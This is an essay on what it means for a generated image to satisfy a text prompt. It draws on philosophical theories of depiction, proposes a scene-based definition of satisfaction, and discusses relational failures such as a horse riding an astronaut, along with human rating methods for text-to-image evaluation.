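# What It Means for a Generated Image to Faithfully Satisfy an Instruction

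## Prompts, pictures and what it is to depict something

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People mostly use the prompt as an instruction, describing what they want a picture of and expecting the result to match. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with that company's tools alone. Whether an image matches its prompt is often obvious at a glance, but judging this always depends on some view of what the picture shows. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how pictures come to show things, without settling the question. They mostly did not have prompts in mind, so their theories need some adapting before they apply to generated images.

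### How a prompt becomes an image

Many image generators are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train these models on captioned images. They add random noise to an image and train a neural network to estimate that noise from the noisy image and its caption. When a user enters a prompt, a text encoder turns it into a list of numbers. The program then starts with pure random noise, and the network removes the noise a little at a time, using the encoded prompt at every step, until a picture remains.

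The user writes the prompt but does not choose the starting noise. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, point out that the encoded prompt stays the same throughout generation, so differences between runs come chiefly from that noise. When they gave the generator Hunyuan-DiT one elaborate prompt about a snow-owl priestess, different starting noises produced drastically different pictures.

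Some of what appears in the picture therefore depends little on the prompt. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the random starting noise strongly influences colours and poses, whatever the prompt means. A lion and a cat generated separately from the same noise often share a broad layout. The noise also affects whether the image fits the prompt. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes some starting noises that lead to well-matched images even when the setting that strengthens the prompt's influence is low, and others that lead to images that drift from the prompt even when it is high.

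To satisfy the invented prompt "a doctor talking to a nurse at a desk without a lamp", an image must show a doctor talking to a nurse, with both of them at a desk. The prompt leaves much else open, including how old they are, whether they are men or women, who is sitting, what they are wearing, whether the desk is oak or steel, whether the setting is a city hospital or a village clinic, and whether the picture looks like a photograph or a watercolour. It prohibits only the lamp, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a floor lamp in the far corner of the room, which is not on the desk, breaks the instruction.

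### Depicting, describing and symbolising

Pictures can represent things in more than one way, but only one of those ways, depiction, is distinctive of pictures. In *Explaining Depiction*, the philosopher Robert Hopkins gives the example of a painting of a seated woman who symbolises Despair. A written description could also represent Despair through a woman who symbolises it, but it would describe the woman, whereas the painting depicts her.

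The distinction also applies to generated images, though this is an inference from Hopkins's example. Suppose the image of the doctor and the nurse includes a wilting plant that viewers take as a symbol of overwork. The image depicts the plant but only symbolises overwork. Or suppose the generator produces an image of an empty desk with a sign reading "doctor and nurse". The image depicts the sign, whose words mention a doctor and a nurse, but it depicts neither of them, so it would not satisfy someone who asked for a picture of the two.

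Hopkins also lists features of depiction that a good theory ought to explain, and two of them matter a lot for prompts. One is that pictures have to be fairly specific. A picture cannot depict something as simply a table, but must depict a more definite sort of table, perhaps a three-legged one with a square top. Greenberg (2021), in *Semantics of Pictorial Space*, makes a similar contrast with language. The sentence "two people are sitting down" implies nothing about their posture or the direction they face, whereas a picture of two people sitting down shows them in a particular posture at a particular angle. A generator therefore has to add details that the prompt doesn't mention, and an added detail is not a fault merely because nobody asked for it.

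The specificity has limits. Greenberg notes that pictures leave open what lies behind the objects in view and outside the frame. If the desk hides the doctor's feet, the image need not give her any particular shoes. One detail can also block another. In an example from Dominic Lopes, another philosopher of depiction, a picture of a man with a full beard leaves open whether he has a dimpled chin.

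The other feature is that a picture can depict only what people can see. Hopkins takes this from the Renaissance theorist Alberti and defends it against the objection that portraits seem to capture character. He says a portrait depicts character only as far as it is visible, in the curl of the lips or the furrowing of the brows. Hopkins does not discuss the problem this raises for the example, which is that nobody can see a medical qualification. Strictly, the image may depict only a person with a white coat and a stethoscope, whom viewers take to be a doctor. One could reply that people can usually tell doctors by their dress, at least at work, and that this is visible enough. That seems reasonable, but it means an image of a doctor in ordinary clothes could fail the prompt, even though plenty of doctors dress that way.

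A picture's pictorial content is what it represents and how it represents it, whether or not anything is really that way. Philosophers commonly divide this into singular content, the particular individuals the picture is of, and attributive content, the properties and relations it attributes to what it shows. Kramskoy's 1873 portrait of Tolstoy shows him dark-haired and seated in a black smock, while Repin's 1901 portrait shows him grey-haired and standing in a white one. The two portraits have the same singular content, Tolstoy, but different attributive content. A picture can also attribute properties that its subject lacks, as in Hopkins's example of a picture that shows the Eiffel Tower as blue.

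A picture need not have any singular content. Many genre paintings show a peasant or a drinker without depicting a particular one, and the constructed prompt calls for an image of this kind. If the image has the right attributive content (a doctor, a nurse, a desk, talk, no lamp), it cannot depict the wrong person. It could if the prompt named a real doctor.

### Four accounts of how pictures get their content

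The oldest idea is that pictures represent things by looking like them. Nelson Goodman attacked it in *Languages of Art* (1968), the book that did most to start the modern debate. He wrote of its simplest form, that one thing depicts another if and only if it appreciably resembles it, that "more error could hardly be compressed into so short a formula". Hardly anything depicts itself, even though everything resembles itself. Resemblance is also mutual, so the Duke of Wellington resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but the Duke is not a picture of anything. And a painting usually looks much more like a copy of itself than like its subject, yet it doesn't depict the copy.

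These are good arguments against the formula, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) observes, no philosopher seems to have proposed it. Defenders of resemblance want it to explain what makes a representation pictorial, and they can say that something else makes it a representation. They do have to meet a further challenge from Goodman. An object has many aspects (the thing in front of him, he wrote, is "a man, a swarm of atoms, a complex of cells, a fiddler"), and a picture cannot copy them all, so they must say in which respects a picture has to resemble its subject.

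John Hyman explains depiction in terms of shape and colour. By shape he means occlusion shape, the flat outline an object presents from a given point of view. A round coin seen at a slant, for example, has an elliptical occlusion shape. Hyman holds that each region of a picture's surface has exactly the occlusion shape of whatever it depicts, seen from the viewpoint implied in the picture. On his account, the marks determine only the shapes and colours of the things in the picture, whatever the artist intended and however viewers react. Which individual the picture is of normally depends on the artist's intention, and viewers find a girl or a cat among the shapes because they can recognise girls and cats.

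Catharine Abell gives resemblance a larger role. She thinks different pictures resemble their subjects in different respects, and that the maker's intentions determine which respects count. These are the respects by which the maker meant to bring the subject to viewers' minds, partly through their recognising that intention. Critics object that viewers would then have to know the maker's intentions before they could tell what the picture shows. Abell replies that the context often makes them clear. Both she and Hyman also have to explain how a picture of nobody in particular, such as a doctor who does not exist, can resemble its subject, since most prompts like the constructed one produce pictures of this kind. Hyman points out that "Socrates resembles a satyr" can be true although there are no satyrs. Abell suggests that a picture of something merely possible would resemble that thing if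 it existed.

Goodman's own theory treats pictures as labels. A portrait stands for its sitter much as a name does, and what it stands for depends on the colours on its surface and the rules of its symbol system, not on what its maker was thinking. Pictures differ from words because in a pictorial system the smallest change in a line's thickness or colour can change what the symbol represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains how he handled pictures without an individual subject. The eagle beside a dictionary entry refers to every eagle, and a picture of a unicorn refers to nothing but still belongs to a recognisable class of pictures. Richard Wollheim objected that someone who can recognise a picture of a cat and knows what dogs look like can recognise a picture of a dog without further lessons, while knowing the French word for "cat" doesn't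 help with the French word for "dog". A partial answer is that people seem to pick up some conventional systems, such as guitar tablature, in the same way. It is harder to answer the simpler objection that Goodman never stated any of the rules that are supposed to connect pictures with their subjects.

Wollheim located depiction in an experience he called seeing-in. *Depiction* (Hopkins, 2021) describes this as seeing a horse, for example, in a picture while remaining aware of marks on a flat surface. For Wollheim, a picture depicts whatever its maker successfully intended viewers to see in it. Hopkins keeps that framework and tries to say what the experience consists of. He proposes that viewers experience the marks as resembling the subject in outline shape, which appears to be the same property as Hyman's occlusion shape. Any theory of this type risks making the surface matter too little.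 Flint Schier imagined a blank canvas that somehow causes everyone who looks at it to have the experience of seeing a portrait of Marilyn Monroe, even though the canvas presumably depicts nothing.

Schier proposed that a picture of a dog triggers the ability people use to recognise dogs. The picture's content is whatever competent viewers can recognise in it this way, without learning a separate rule for each new subject. Lopes built this idea into a broader theory in which pictures carry visual information from their subjects and viewers need skills suited to the particular style. This is a natural way to think about generated images, since most people check them by recognising things in them. One difficulty is that the other theorists can agree that pictures trigger recognition and still ask why these marks trigger it. Another is that Lopes's claim that pictures carry information from their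 subjects fits a portrait better than an image of a doctor who never existed.

Most of these accounts rely on the maker's intention somewhere. Hyman needs it to settle who a portrait is of, Abell to select the relevant resemblances, and Wollheim to separate what a picture depicts from whatever else people see in it. This is usually unproblematic for an oil painting, because the same person had the idea and applied the paint. A generated image has no such person. The requester chose the words but made none of the marks, the network made the marks without (on most views) intending anything, and random noise helped determine the poses and colours. The theories were not designed to decide how much of the maker's role passes to the requester, and this gap is one reason people can agree about every object in an image and still disagree about whether it satisfies the prompt.

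There are three main answers to what it means for an image to satisfy a prompt. The first is that the scene the image depicts makes the prompt true. The second is that suitable viewers can see in the image what the prompt calls for. The third is that the image matches what the requester meant.

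## The view that the pictured scene must make the prompt true

When someone asks for a picture of a doctor talking to a nurse, the obvious test is whether a doctor is talking to a nurse in the pictured scene. To make that test precise, the truth view needs an account of what makes a picture accurate about a scene. Greenberg developed one for pictures that report on the world.

### Greenberg's three-part model

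Greenberg's main example is a print of the Great Sphinx that French scholars published in the early 1800s as part of a project to document Egypt. The Sphinx has no nose. The Pyramid of Khafre stands on the left, the Pyramid of Khufu is just visible on the right, and there is a horse and rider in front.

The print's singular content includes the Sphinx and the two pyramids. Its attributive content includes the Sphinx's shape, its position relative to the pyramids and the angle of the light. The print's target is the scene its makers wanted it to show accurately, which is the Giza Plateau at a certain time and from a certain spot. The print is accurate if its content holds at its target. That requires the Sphinx and the pyramids to be there, with the shapes and positions that the print gives them.

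Greenberg treats a scene as a possible world (a complete way things could be) together with a viewpoint. The viewpoint is a place, a time and a direction, and nobody has to be standing there. The print's content would not hold in a world where nobody had built Khafre's pyramid, in the actual world at an earlier time when the Sphinx still had its nose, or from any spot where Khafre's pyramid is out of sight.

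Greenberg argues that a picture's target is separate from its content, even though both are the Sphinx in the case of the print. In his example, an artist sits down in a forest to draw what is in front of him, hallucinates a cube that he saw on his desk the day before, and draws the cube on the desk. The drawing is inaccurate because he set out to draw the forest, but an identical drawing made at the desk would be accurate. Both drawings show the same cube on the same desk, so the difference in accuracy must come from the scene he was trying to draw.

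The model covers only pictures used to assert something, such as scientific illustrations and news photographs. Greenberg thinks that Ikea assembly diagrams, which give instructions, have no target, and that it is probably a mistake to ask whether they are accurate. Most generated images don't assert anything either, but they are made in response to instructions rather than to give them. Socher, in *A Picture Is a Patchwork of Color*, notes that a pedestrian WALK sign directs people to walk by picturing someone walking, so pedestrians comply by doing what the figure does. A prompt gives its instruction in words, and the picture has to match it.

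### From accuracy to satisfaction

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the mistake is in the list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and John Searle later used it to classify speech acts: an assertion should fit the world, while an order should get the world to fit it. The Sphinx print is like the detective's list, whereas a prompt is like the shopper's list and the generated image is like the groceries. If the image doesn't match the prompt, the mistake is therefore in the image.

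In *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, Grzankowski compares pictures with desires. A desire isn't true or false, but its content can be, and rain tomorrow satisfies a desire for rain tomorrow by making that content true. He thinks a picture's accuracy likewise depends on the truth of a proposition, the kind of thing that a declarative sentence expresses. He does not discuss prompts, and extending the comparison to them takes some care, because people who type "a doctor talking to a nurse" usually want an image of that scene rather than a real conversation between a doctor and a nurse.

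Some philosophers deny that pictures express propositions. Tim Crane and Mark Sainsbury point to things we can do with sentences but not with pictures, such as deny something. Grzankowski replies that this shows only that pictures can't express some propositions. A language with no word for fifteen could not express that there are fifteen coins on the table, but its other sentences would still express propositions. He also imagines someone doubting a picture of a man jumping over a moving car, and a friend replying, "That's possible." The friend's "that" seems to refer to a proposition, that the man jumps over the car, and the picture seems to have supplied it. The argument is reasonable, but the truth view doesn't depend on it. The view requires that pictures be accurate of some scenes and not others, which Crane's side can also accept.

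A prompt also differs from the Sphinx print in that it allows many scenes and doesn't single out one as the target. Greenberg discusses a similar case, in which an architect draws how a house would look after alterations. The client has described the alterations but not, for example, the direction of the sunlight. Greenberg therefore lets the target be a set of scenes, and counts the drawing as accurate if its content holds in at least one of them.

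That rule is too lenient for prompts. A close-up of a doctor's face accurately depicts some scene in which she is talking to a nurse just outside the frame, so it would satisfy the prompt without showing a nurse. A stricter rule, adapted from Greenberg's model but not his own, avoids this. Let S be the set of scenes compatible with what the image shows, and D the set of scenes that make the prompt true. The image satisfies the prompt if and only if every scene in S is also in D (S ⊆ D). The close-up fails because S includes scenes in which the doctor is talking to a patient instead.

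Suppose the image depicts a doctor in her fifties talking to a male nurse across a steel desk. The scenes in S differ in what is in the drawers and what lies outside the frame, but in all of them a doctor is talking to a nurse, so S lies within D. D also contains scenes with younger doctors and wooden desks, and is much larger than S. Because pictures are more specific than prompts, no image could satisfy an ordinary prompt if S had to equal D.

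The main attraction of the view is that it explains why an image may add details but may not omit what the prompt requires. It also handles prompts whose form no picture can copy, such as "a cat or a dog on a sofa". No picture depicts a choice between two animals, but a picture of a cat on a sofa plainly satisfies the prompt. The definition gives this result because D includes scenes with cats as well as scenes with dogs. It also gives the same verdict for any two prompts that mean the same thing, even if their wording differs.

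Because scenes include viewpoints, the definition covers requests such as "a street seen from above". It can also separate two readings of "a dog to the left of a car", which could mean the viewer's left or the car's own left. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) tests generators on relations of this kind, and its scores for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 range from 27.2 to 87.7, depending on the type of prompt and the aspect under test. Anyone applying the definition has to check style separately, because "watercolour" in "a watercolour of a doctor" describes the image rather than the doctor.

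### Which scenes does an image allow?

The hard part is deciding what belongs in S. If it included every scene that would look identical to the image from the right spot, it would include scenes with actors in costume, wax figures, or a doctor and nurse silently mouthing words, and no image could satisfy a prompt about a doctor talking to a nurse.

Even with simple shapes, it can be unclear what a picture depicts. Greenberg, in *Seven Puzzles of Pictorial Content*, points out that a line drawing of a cube seen straight on is a square, and so is a line drawing of a long box seen from one end. He asks whether the first drawing depicts a cube and the second a long box, although the two are identical, and leaves the question open. He raises the same problem about Ames rooms, which are distorted rooms that look normal through a peephole. One reader, appealing to the art historian Ernst Gombrich,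 replies that habit makes some of the difference, since people might well take such drawings to show Ames rooms if those were as common as ordinary ones.

Defenders of the truth view can restrict S to the scenes compatible with what the image depicts, whatever the right theory of depiction turns out to be. This excludes the wax figures, provided the image does depict people. But the definition then can't be used to settle a dispute over whether the image depicts a doctor.

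Another of Greenberg's puzzles shows that the definition can be too permissive. He asks whether a portrait of Lady Gaga depicts her as having lungs. Whatever the answer, every ordinary scene with a living singer in it contains a pair of lungs, so a plain head-and-shoulders portrait would satisfy "a singer and a pair of lungs", even though someone who typed that prompt would not be happy with it. The simplest fix is to include in D only scenes in which the things the prompt asks for are visible from the viewpoint. Greenberg's model already has a suitable notion of visibility, which counts an object as visible if some part of it would project onto the picture.

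### A horse riding an astronaut

In *Horse rides astronaut* (2022), Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and critic of AI companies, proposed the most famous test of whether generators get relations right. Generators could already draw an astronaut riding a horse, but when asked for a horse riding an astronaut, Google's Imagen failed in all four attempts that Marcus examined.

An image of an astronaut on a horse contains the horse, the astronaut and the riding mentioned in "a horse riding an astronaut". It would pass a checklist of those items, but it doesn't meet the definition, because the astronaut is the rider in every scene in S and the horse is the rider in every scene in D. Other prompts produced similar mistakes. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, recalls that the images from June 2022 usually had all the right pieces but combined them in the most plausible way, so the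 astronaut wore the lipstick intended for the fox.

Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, traced such failures to what the models had seen most often in training. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, refined this explanation by testing ten actions, including chasing, riding and feeding, in both directions. Asked for a mouse chasing a cat, the models often drew the reverse. But they could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is also rare, so Malakouti and Kovashka concluded that the errors arise because the opposite scene is common, and not just because the requested one is rare. The bias also affects less unusual prompts. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew a dog chasing a cat correctly 21 times out of 30 and did much worse with a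 cat chasing a dog.

Those models are now old. In June 2025, Marcus found in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 still failed to depict a horse riding an astronaut in four out of four attempts. That month, Alexander won a three-year bet that AI would master a set of similar prompts. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that this settled the general problem of building wholes correctly from their parts.

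More recent generators can draw the horse. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle. The model also added a police car, a falling slice of pizza and a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". These additions don't count against the image under the definition, because the prompt is still true of the scene.

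That is one image, but there are also larger collections. In *Seeing vs. Believing*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 400 scenes, mostly with reversed roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. They generated the images from detailed descriptions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and had people remove the unclear ones, so the collection shows that the generator can produce such scenes, but not how often it succeeds.

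Relations in general remain harder for image generators than objects. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), no model scores above 43.32 on interactions involving physical contact, which presumably include riding, while most score above 50 on interactions without contact. *Draw and Tell* (2026) uses prompts such as "a bottle right of a train" and sorts the failed images by error. For the ordinary versions of two generators, 39 of these images contained both objects in the wrong arrangement, and only 8 lacked the object whose position the prompt specified.

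Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that simply making the models larger won't solve such problems. The recent successes don't clearly refute this, because model size may not explain them. A later note on Lovering and Pavlick's study attributes them partly to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model directly for getting such prompts right, and predicts that the underlying weakness will persist in subtler forms.

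### Complying with the prompt and being accurate about the world

An image can match its prompt exactly and still misrepresent the world. Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's 1804 coronation shows the emperor's mother watching from a box in Notre-Dame, although she stayed away. If someone asks a generator for "Napoleon's coronation with his mother watching", an image like David's follows the prompt but is historically inaccurate. An image with her seat empty might be accurate, but it wouldn't be what the person asked for.

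On Greenberg's model, the image can be judged for accuracy when someone uses it to tell people how things are or were. A requester might put the image of the doctor and nurse in a news report about a particular hospital, implying that it shows two of the staff. The image would then have a target and would probably be inaccurate, but it would satisfy the original prompt as well as before.

Sometimes accuracy is part of the request. "Napoleon's coronation as it really happened" is true only of scenes that match the event, so an image must be accurate to comply. Many historical prompts are less clear. Suppose someone asks for a Roman banquet and gets one with tomatoes, which reached Europe centuries later. A Roman banquet with tomatoes is possible, so strictly the image satisfies the prompt. But the requester may well have wanted a banquet that Romans could have held, and in that case D should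 exclude banquets with tomatoes. Part of the quarrel over the historical images that Google's Gemini produced in 2024 came from this ambiguity. Under the definition, the two sides disagree about what belongs in D, though the definition doesn't settle which side is right.

The same choice arises with the laws of nature. In *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), an image of someone knocking over a glass should show spilled water, even though the prompt doesn't mention any. This makes sense if D contains only scenes that obey ordinary physics. Other prompts suspend the ordinary rules, so an image can comply only by breaking them. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) includes a simplified test of this kind, with 198 prompts based on 33 rules. Most models scored poorly when the rules differed from the real ones, which suggests that a model can fail a prompt by keeping to the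 real rules.

### Impossible pictures and near misses

Pictures with impossible content expose a technical flaw in the definition. M. C. Escher's *Ascending and Descending* shows a staircase that climbs all the way round a roof and ends where it began. No possible scene fits the picture, so S is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so by the definition Escher's print satisfies every prompt, including the one about the doctor and the nurse.

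Requiring S to contain at least one scene would block this, but then the print satisfies no prompt at all, not even "a staircase that climbs in a loop for ever". That is hard to accept, since the print seems to be exactly what someone giving that prompt asked for. A defender could let S and D include impossible scenes, as some philosophers use impossible worlds to make sense of contradictory sentences. But they would then have to say which impossible scenes fit the print, and ordinary geometry no longer helps.

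Some impossible requests don't need this treatment. Lopes observes that a sentence can describe a tomato as red all over and green all over, but no picture can depict one. If someone asks for that tomato, D is empty and the amended definition rejects every image, which seems right. The definition is therefore a problem only for impossibilities that pictures can show.

Near misses are a more common problem. An image either satisfies the definition or it doesn't, but people readily say that one failure is closer than another. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) gave ChatGPT three chances at each of 17 unusual requests. It failed 11 of them in November 2024 and 4 in July 2025, and he wrote that most of the wrong images had also come much closer. When he asked for a rabbit with human ears, the first attempt had ears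 that looked somewhat human but were as long as a rabbit's, and he called it close.

Greenberg avoids degrees of accuracy by defining accuracy as perfect accuracy, or something very near it. Grzankowski suggests treating a picture's content as a long list of claims and counting how many are true. He notes that someone who holds up David's painting and says "This is not how it was" might be rejecting the whole scene or a single detail. One could similarly divide a prompt into parts and count how many the image satisfies.

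However, counting gives a badly misleading score for the horse prompt. The prompt makes four claims: there is a horse, there is an astronaut, one is riding the other, and the horse is the rider. An ordinary picture of an astronaut on horseback satisfies three of them but misses the point of the request. Giving the last claim more weight would fix the score, but nothing in S or D determines how much weight it should have. A teacher who wants a cheerful poster about space and animals might keep the picture, while an editor illustrating Marcus's essay couldn't use it.

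## The view that satisfaction depends on what viewers can see in the image

According to the viewer view, an image satisfies a prompt if suitable viewers can see in it what the prompt calls for. This fits what people usually do when they disagree about whether an image depicts a doctor, which is look at it again. The truth view can't settle that disagreement, because anyone applying it must already know what the image depicts. The viewer view borrows from Wollheim, Schier and Hopkins, who were explaining what pictures depict and didn't discuss prompts, so applying it to generated images is an inference from their work.

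The view easily handles two cases that were problems for the truth view. Nobody can see lungs in an ordinary portrait of a singer, so the portrait doesn't satisfy "a singer and a pair of lungs". People can see an endlessly climbing staircase in Escher's print, although no possible scene contains one, so the print satisfies a request for one.

### Seeing a doctor in a flat surface

Wollheim developed his account of seeing-in partly by criticising Gombrich, who compared looking at pictures to looking at the duck-rabbit drawing, which people can see as a duck or as a rabbit but not as both at once. Wollheim took him to mean that viewers switch between seeing the canvas and seeing the scene. He thought they see both together, in a single experience with two aspects. The configurational aspect is the viewer's awareness of the marked surface, and the recognitional aspect is her awareness of what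 she makes out in it. Someone looking at the image of the doctor and the nurse is aware of a flat screen with patches of white and blue and, in the same experience, of a woman in a white coat behind a desk. Hills, in *Richard Wollheim on the Art of Painting*, explains why Wollheim thought the two aspects inseparable. The viewer sees the surface in this particular way only because she is using it to make out absent things, and she can make them out only by way of the surface.

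To show how this experience gives rise to depiction, Wollheim imagined a community whose members can already see things in surfaces. One of them marks a surface, intending the others to see a bison in it, and they do. The surface depicts a bison once the community counts anyone who sees a bison there as seeing it correctly, and anyone who sees something else, or nothing, as seeing it incorrectly.

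Vision science offers some support for seeing-in. *Triangulating Depiction* (Marchetti, 2025) draws on the psychologists Reinhard Niederée and Dieter Heyer, who point out that pictures give the eyes conflicting information. Shading and perspective suggest depth, while the comparison between the two eyes' views indicates a flat surface. Niederée and Heyer propose that the visual system handles this conflict by representing the surface and the scene separately, which would explain why viewers are aware of both.

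Schier's theory relies instead on viewers' ordinary ability to recognise things. Briscoe (2016) offers some support for this in *Depiction, Pictorial Experience, and Vision Science*, arguing that seeing things in pictures and seeing them face to face are experiences of the same psychological kind. As Wollheim noted, the ability also transfers from pictures to real things, so someone who has only seen stethoscopes in pictures can recognise a real one.

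Hopkins bases his own account of seeing-in on outline shape, which is the solid angle that an object takes up at a given point. In *Explaining Depiction* he imagines looking at a pyramid through a misty window and tracing its contours on the glass with a finger. The tracing is flat, colourless and tiny, but it takes up the same angle at the eye as the pyramid does. (A pyramid 230 metres wide seen from 460 metres away takes up about the same angle as a tracing 25 centimetres wide seen from 50 centimetres.) Each part of the tracing, from the wide base to the narrow tip, also takes up the same angle as the matching part of the pyramid. For Hopkins, to see a pyramid in the tracing is to experience the tracing as resembling a pyramid in outline shape. Lopes objects that viewers may notice this resemblance only after they have seen what the picture shows, in which case the resemblance can't explain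 how they saw it.

### One prompt, several styles

A charcoal sketch, a photograph-like image and a cartoon can all satisfy "a doctor talking to a nurse", although they share few colours or textures. On this view, they do so because people can see a doctor talking to a nurse in each of them. In Hopkins's version of the view, seeing-in always involves outline shape but only sometimes involves colour, so a charcoal drawing can depict a robin without depicting it as any particular colour. That drawing would satisfy "a robin" but not "a robin with a bright red breast", because nobody can see red in it.

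This view needs a further step to cover cartoons, because their outlines are often wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hopkins allows educated viewers to attribute some oddities, such as strange anatomy, to the style rather than to what the picture depicts. A cartoon doctor with three fingers and a thumb on each hand therefore needn't depict a doctor who has lost two fingers. In a photograph-like image, the same hands would look like an injury or a mistake. Viewers have to know the style to do this, and someone new to cubism may be unable to see the guitar in a cubist painting at all.

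### Asking people what they see

Researchers commonly treat human judgement as the gold standard for testing generators. People who hold the truth view can accept this, but only because humans are good at noticing what an image depicts. On the viewer view, human judgement is more closely tied to satisfaction, because what suitable people can see in the image determines whether it satisfies the prompt.

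Researchers can collect these judgements by splitting the prompt into requirements and asking raters a yes/no question about each. For "a red car", raters say whether there is a car and, if there is, whether it is red. Another method is to have raters choose between two images. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) let raters answer "Image A", "Image B" or "Tie", gave them a checklist of requirements and told them to ignore stylistic preferences. Raters can also give each image an overall score. On the scale in *Generating Fine Details of Entity Interactions* (2025), 1 means the image is irrelevant to the prompt and 5 means it reflects the prompt accurately and naturally.

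The yes/no questions come closest to measuring what people can see. An overall score also reflects other things. On the scale just described, an image with some of the right objects, badly distorted, gets a 2, so a low score may be due to poor drawing. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, found that the rating method can change how generators rank. On one set of prompts, a version of Google's Imagen came narrowly last of four generators when raters used a five-point scale, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last when they answered yes/no questions. Those generators are now old, but the choice of method can probably still change rankings.

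Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested how well image generators handle different cultures in *CulturalFrames*. They recruited 390 people in ten countries to rate 3,637 images of greetings, festivals, meals and other social occasions, with three raters from the relevant country for each image. Raters scored how well the image matched the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1, counting both what the prompt stated and what people in that country would expect. They gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

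That is low, but the raters may still have seen the same things. For a prompt about a Polish family passing a platter of pierogi, one rater wrote that the food wasn't pierogi and gave 0, while another wrote that these weren't traditional Polish dumplings and gave 0.5. They seem to have seen the same dumplings and disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Other raters noticed different faults. In an image of Sikh children in an Indian classroom, one thought the children looked foreign and another objected that Sikh girls don't wear turbans.

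### Faces in clouds and the blank canvas

Clouds and the stains on old walls don't depict anything, even though people see faces in clouds and Leonardo advised looking for landscapes and battles in the stains. Wollheim's reply, already present in his bison story, is that depiction also requires a standard of correctness. He thought the maker's intention supplied that standard.

It is too generous to say that viewers see a generated image correctly whenever they see what the prompt asked for. Suppose someone asks for "a cliff and a man's face" and gets a bare cliff, in which people can find a face among the cracks once they know to look for one. Few requesters would accept that. A better standard would require viewers to see the face without being told to look for it. Raters usually have the prompt in front of them, which may well encourage them to find what it mentions, so a stricter test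 would ask them to describe the image before they read the prompt.

Schier's blank canvas raises a different problem, because everyone sees Marilyn Monroe in it without anyone suggesting it. Wollheim could say that this isn't seeing-in, because seeing-in requires a surface with visible differences and the canvas has none. Critics reply that a theory that requires the marks to correspond to the subject in some definite way no longer explains depiction by the viewer's experience alone.

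That may be a serious problem for a theory of depiction, but the viewer view of prompts can accept it. Its defenders can say that an image satisfies the prompt only if viewers see the right things because of how the marks are arranged. This is easy enough to check, since viewers should stop seeing a nurse if someone paints her out, whereas Schier's canvas has nothing to paint out.

### Which viewers count?

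The hardest objection to answer is that viewers differ in what they know. One of the prompts that Wiles and colleagues found hard to judge was "A bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf". Irn-Bru is a Scottish soft drink, and a rater who doesn't know it can see a bottle of something orange but can't tell whether it is Irn-Bru.

Hopkins's theory predicts this. He argues that to understand a picture of something, a viewer needs only a general competence with pictures and knowledge of what that thing looks like. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) in effect tested the idea in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*. Six raters with postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning answered yes/no questions about landmarks, artistic styles and named things, such as "Does the image depict the Eiffel Tower?" They chose "Unsure" 63% of the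 time. When the researchers put three reference pictures beside each image, the rate fell to 2.5%.

So most of the uncertainty came from not knowing what things look like, as Hopkins would expect. Agreement improved much less, from 0.47 to 0.57, and then to 0.64 when raters could give degrees of similarity instead of a yes or no. With only 30 prompts, the margins of error on these figures overlap. The reference pictures also have a drawback, because whoever or whatever selects them (in this study, an automatic search) helps decide what counts as the right appearance.

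Wollheim restricted the relevant viewers to those who are suitably qualified. An article in Radical Philosophy quotes the phrase "an adequately sensitive, adequately informed, spectator". This restriction doesn't help if the only way to find out whether someone is adequately informed is to check that she sees what the picture depicts. "The image depicts pierogi because competent viewers see pierogi in it" would then mean only that the people who see pierogi in it see pierogi in it.

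Selecting raters can have a similar effect. *KnowVis* (2026) admitted only people who passed a test against reference ratings, and also gave them training and practice rounds. Their agreement on image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction reached 0.72. Some of that agreement presumably comes from teaching everyone the same rules, so it is weak evidence about what other people would see or think.

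This circle can be avoided. Following Hopkins, we could call a viewer competent to judge an image of pierogi if she can pick out pierogi on a real plate and can usually tell what other pictures in the same style show. Anyone could test both abilities without mentioning the disputed image. Nayak and colleagues also avoided the circle by choosing raters who were nationals, were born in the country and had spent most of their childhood there. These criteria don't presuppose any particular answer.

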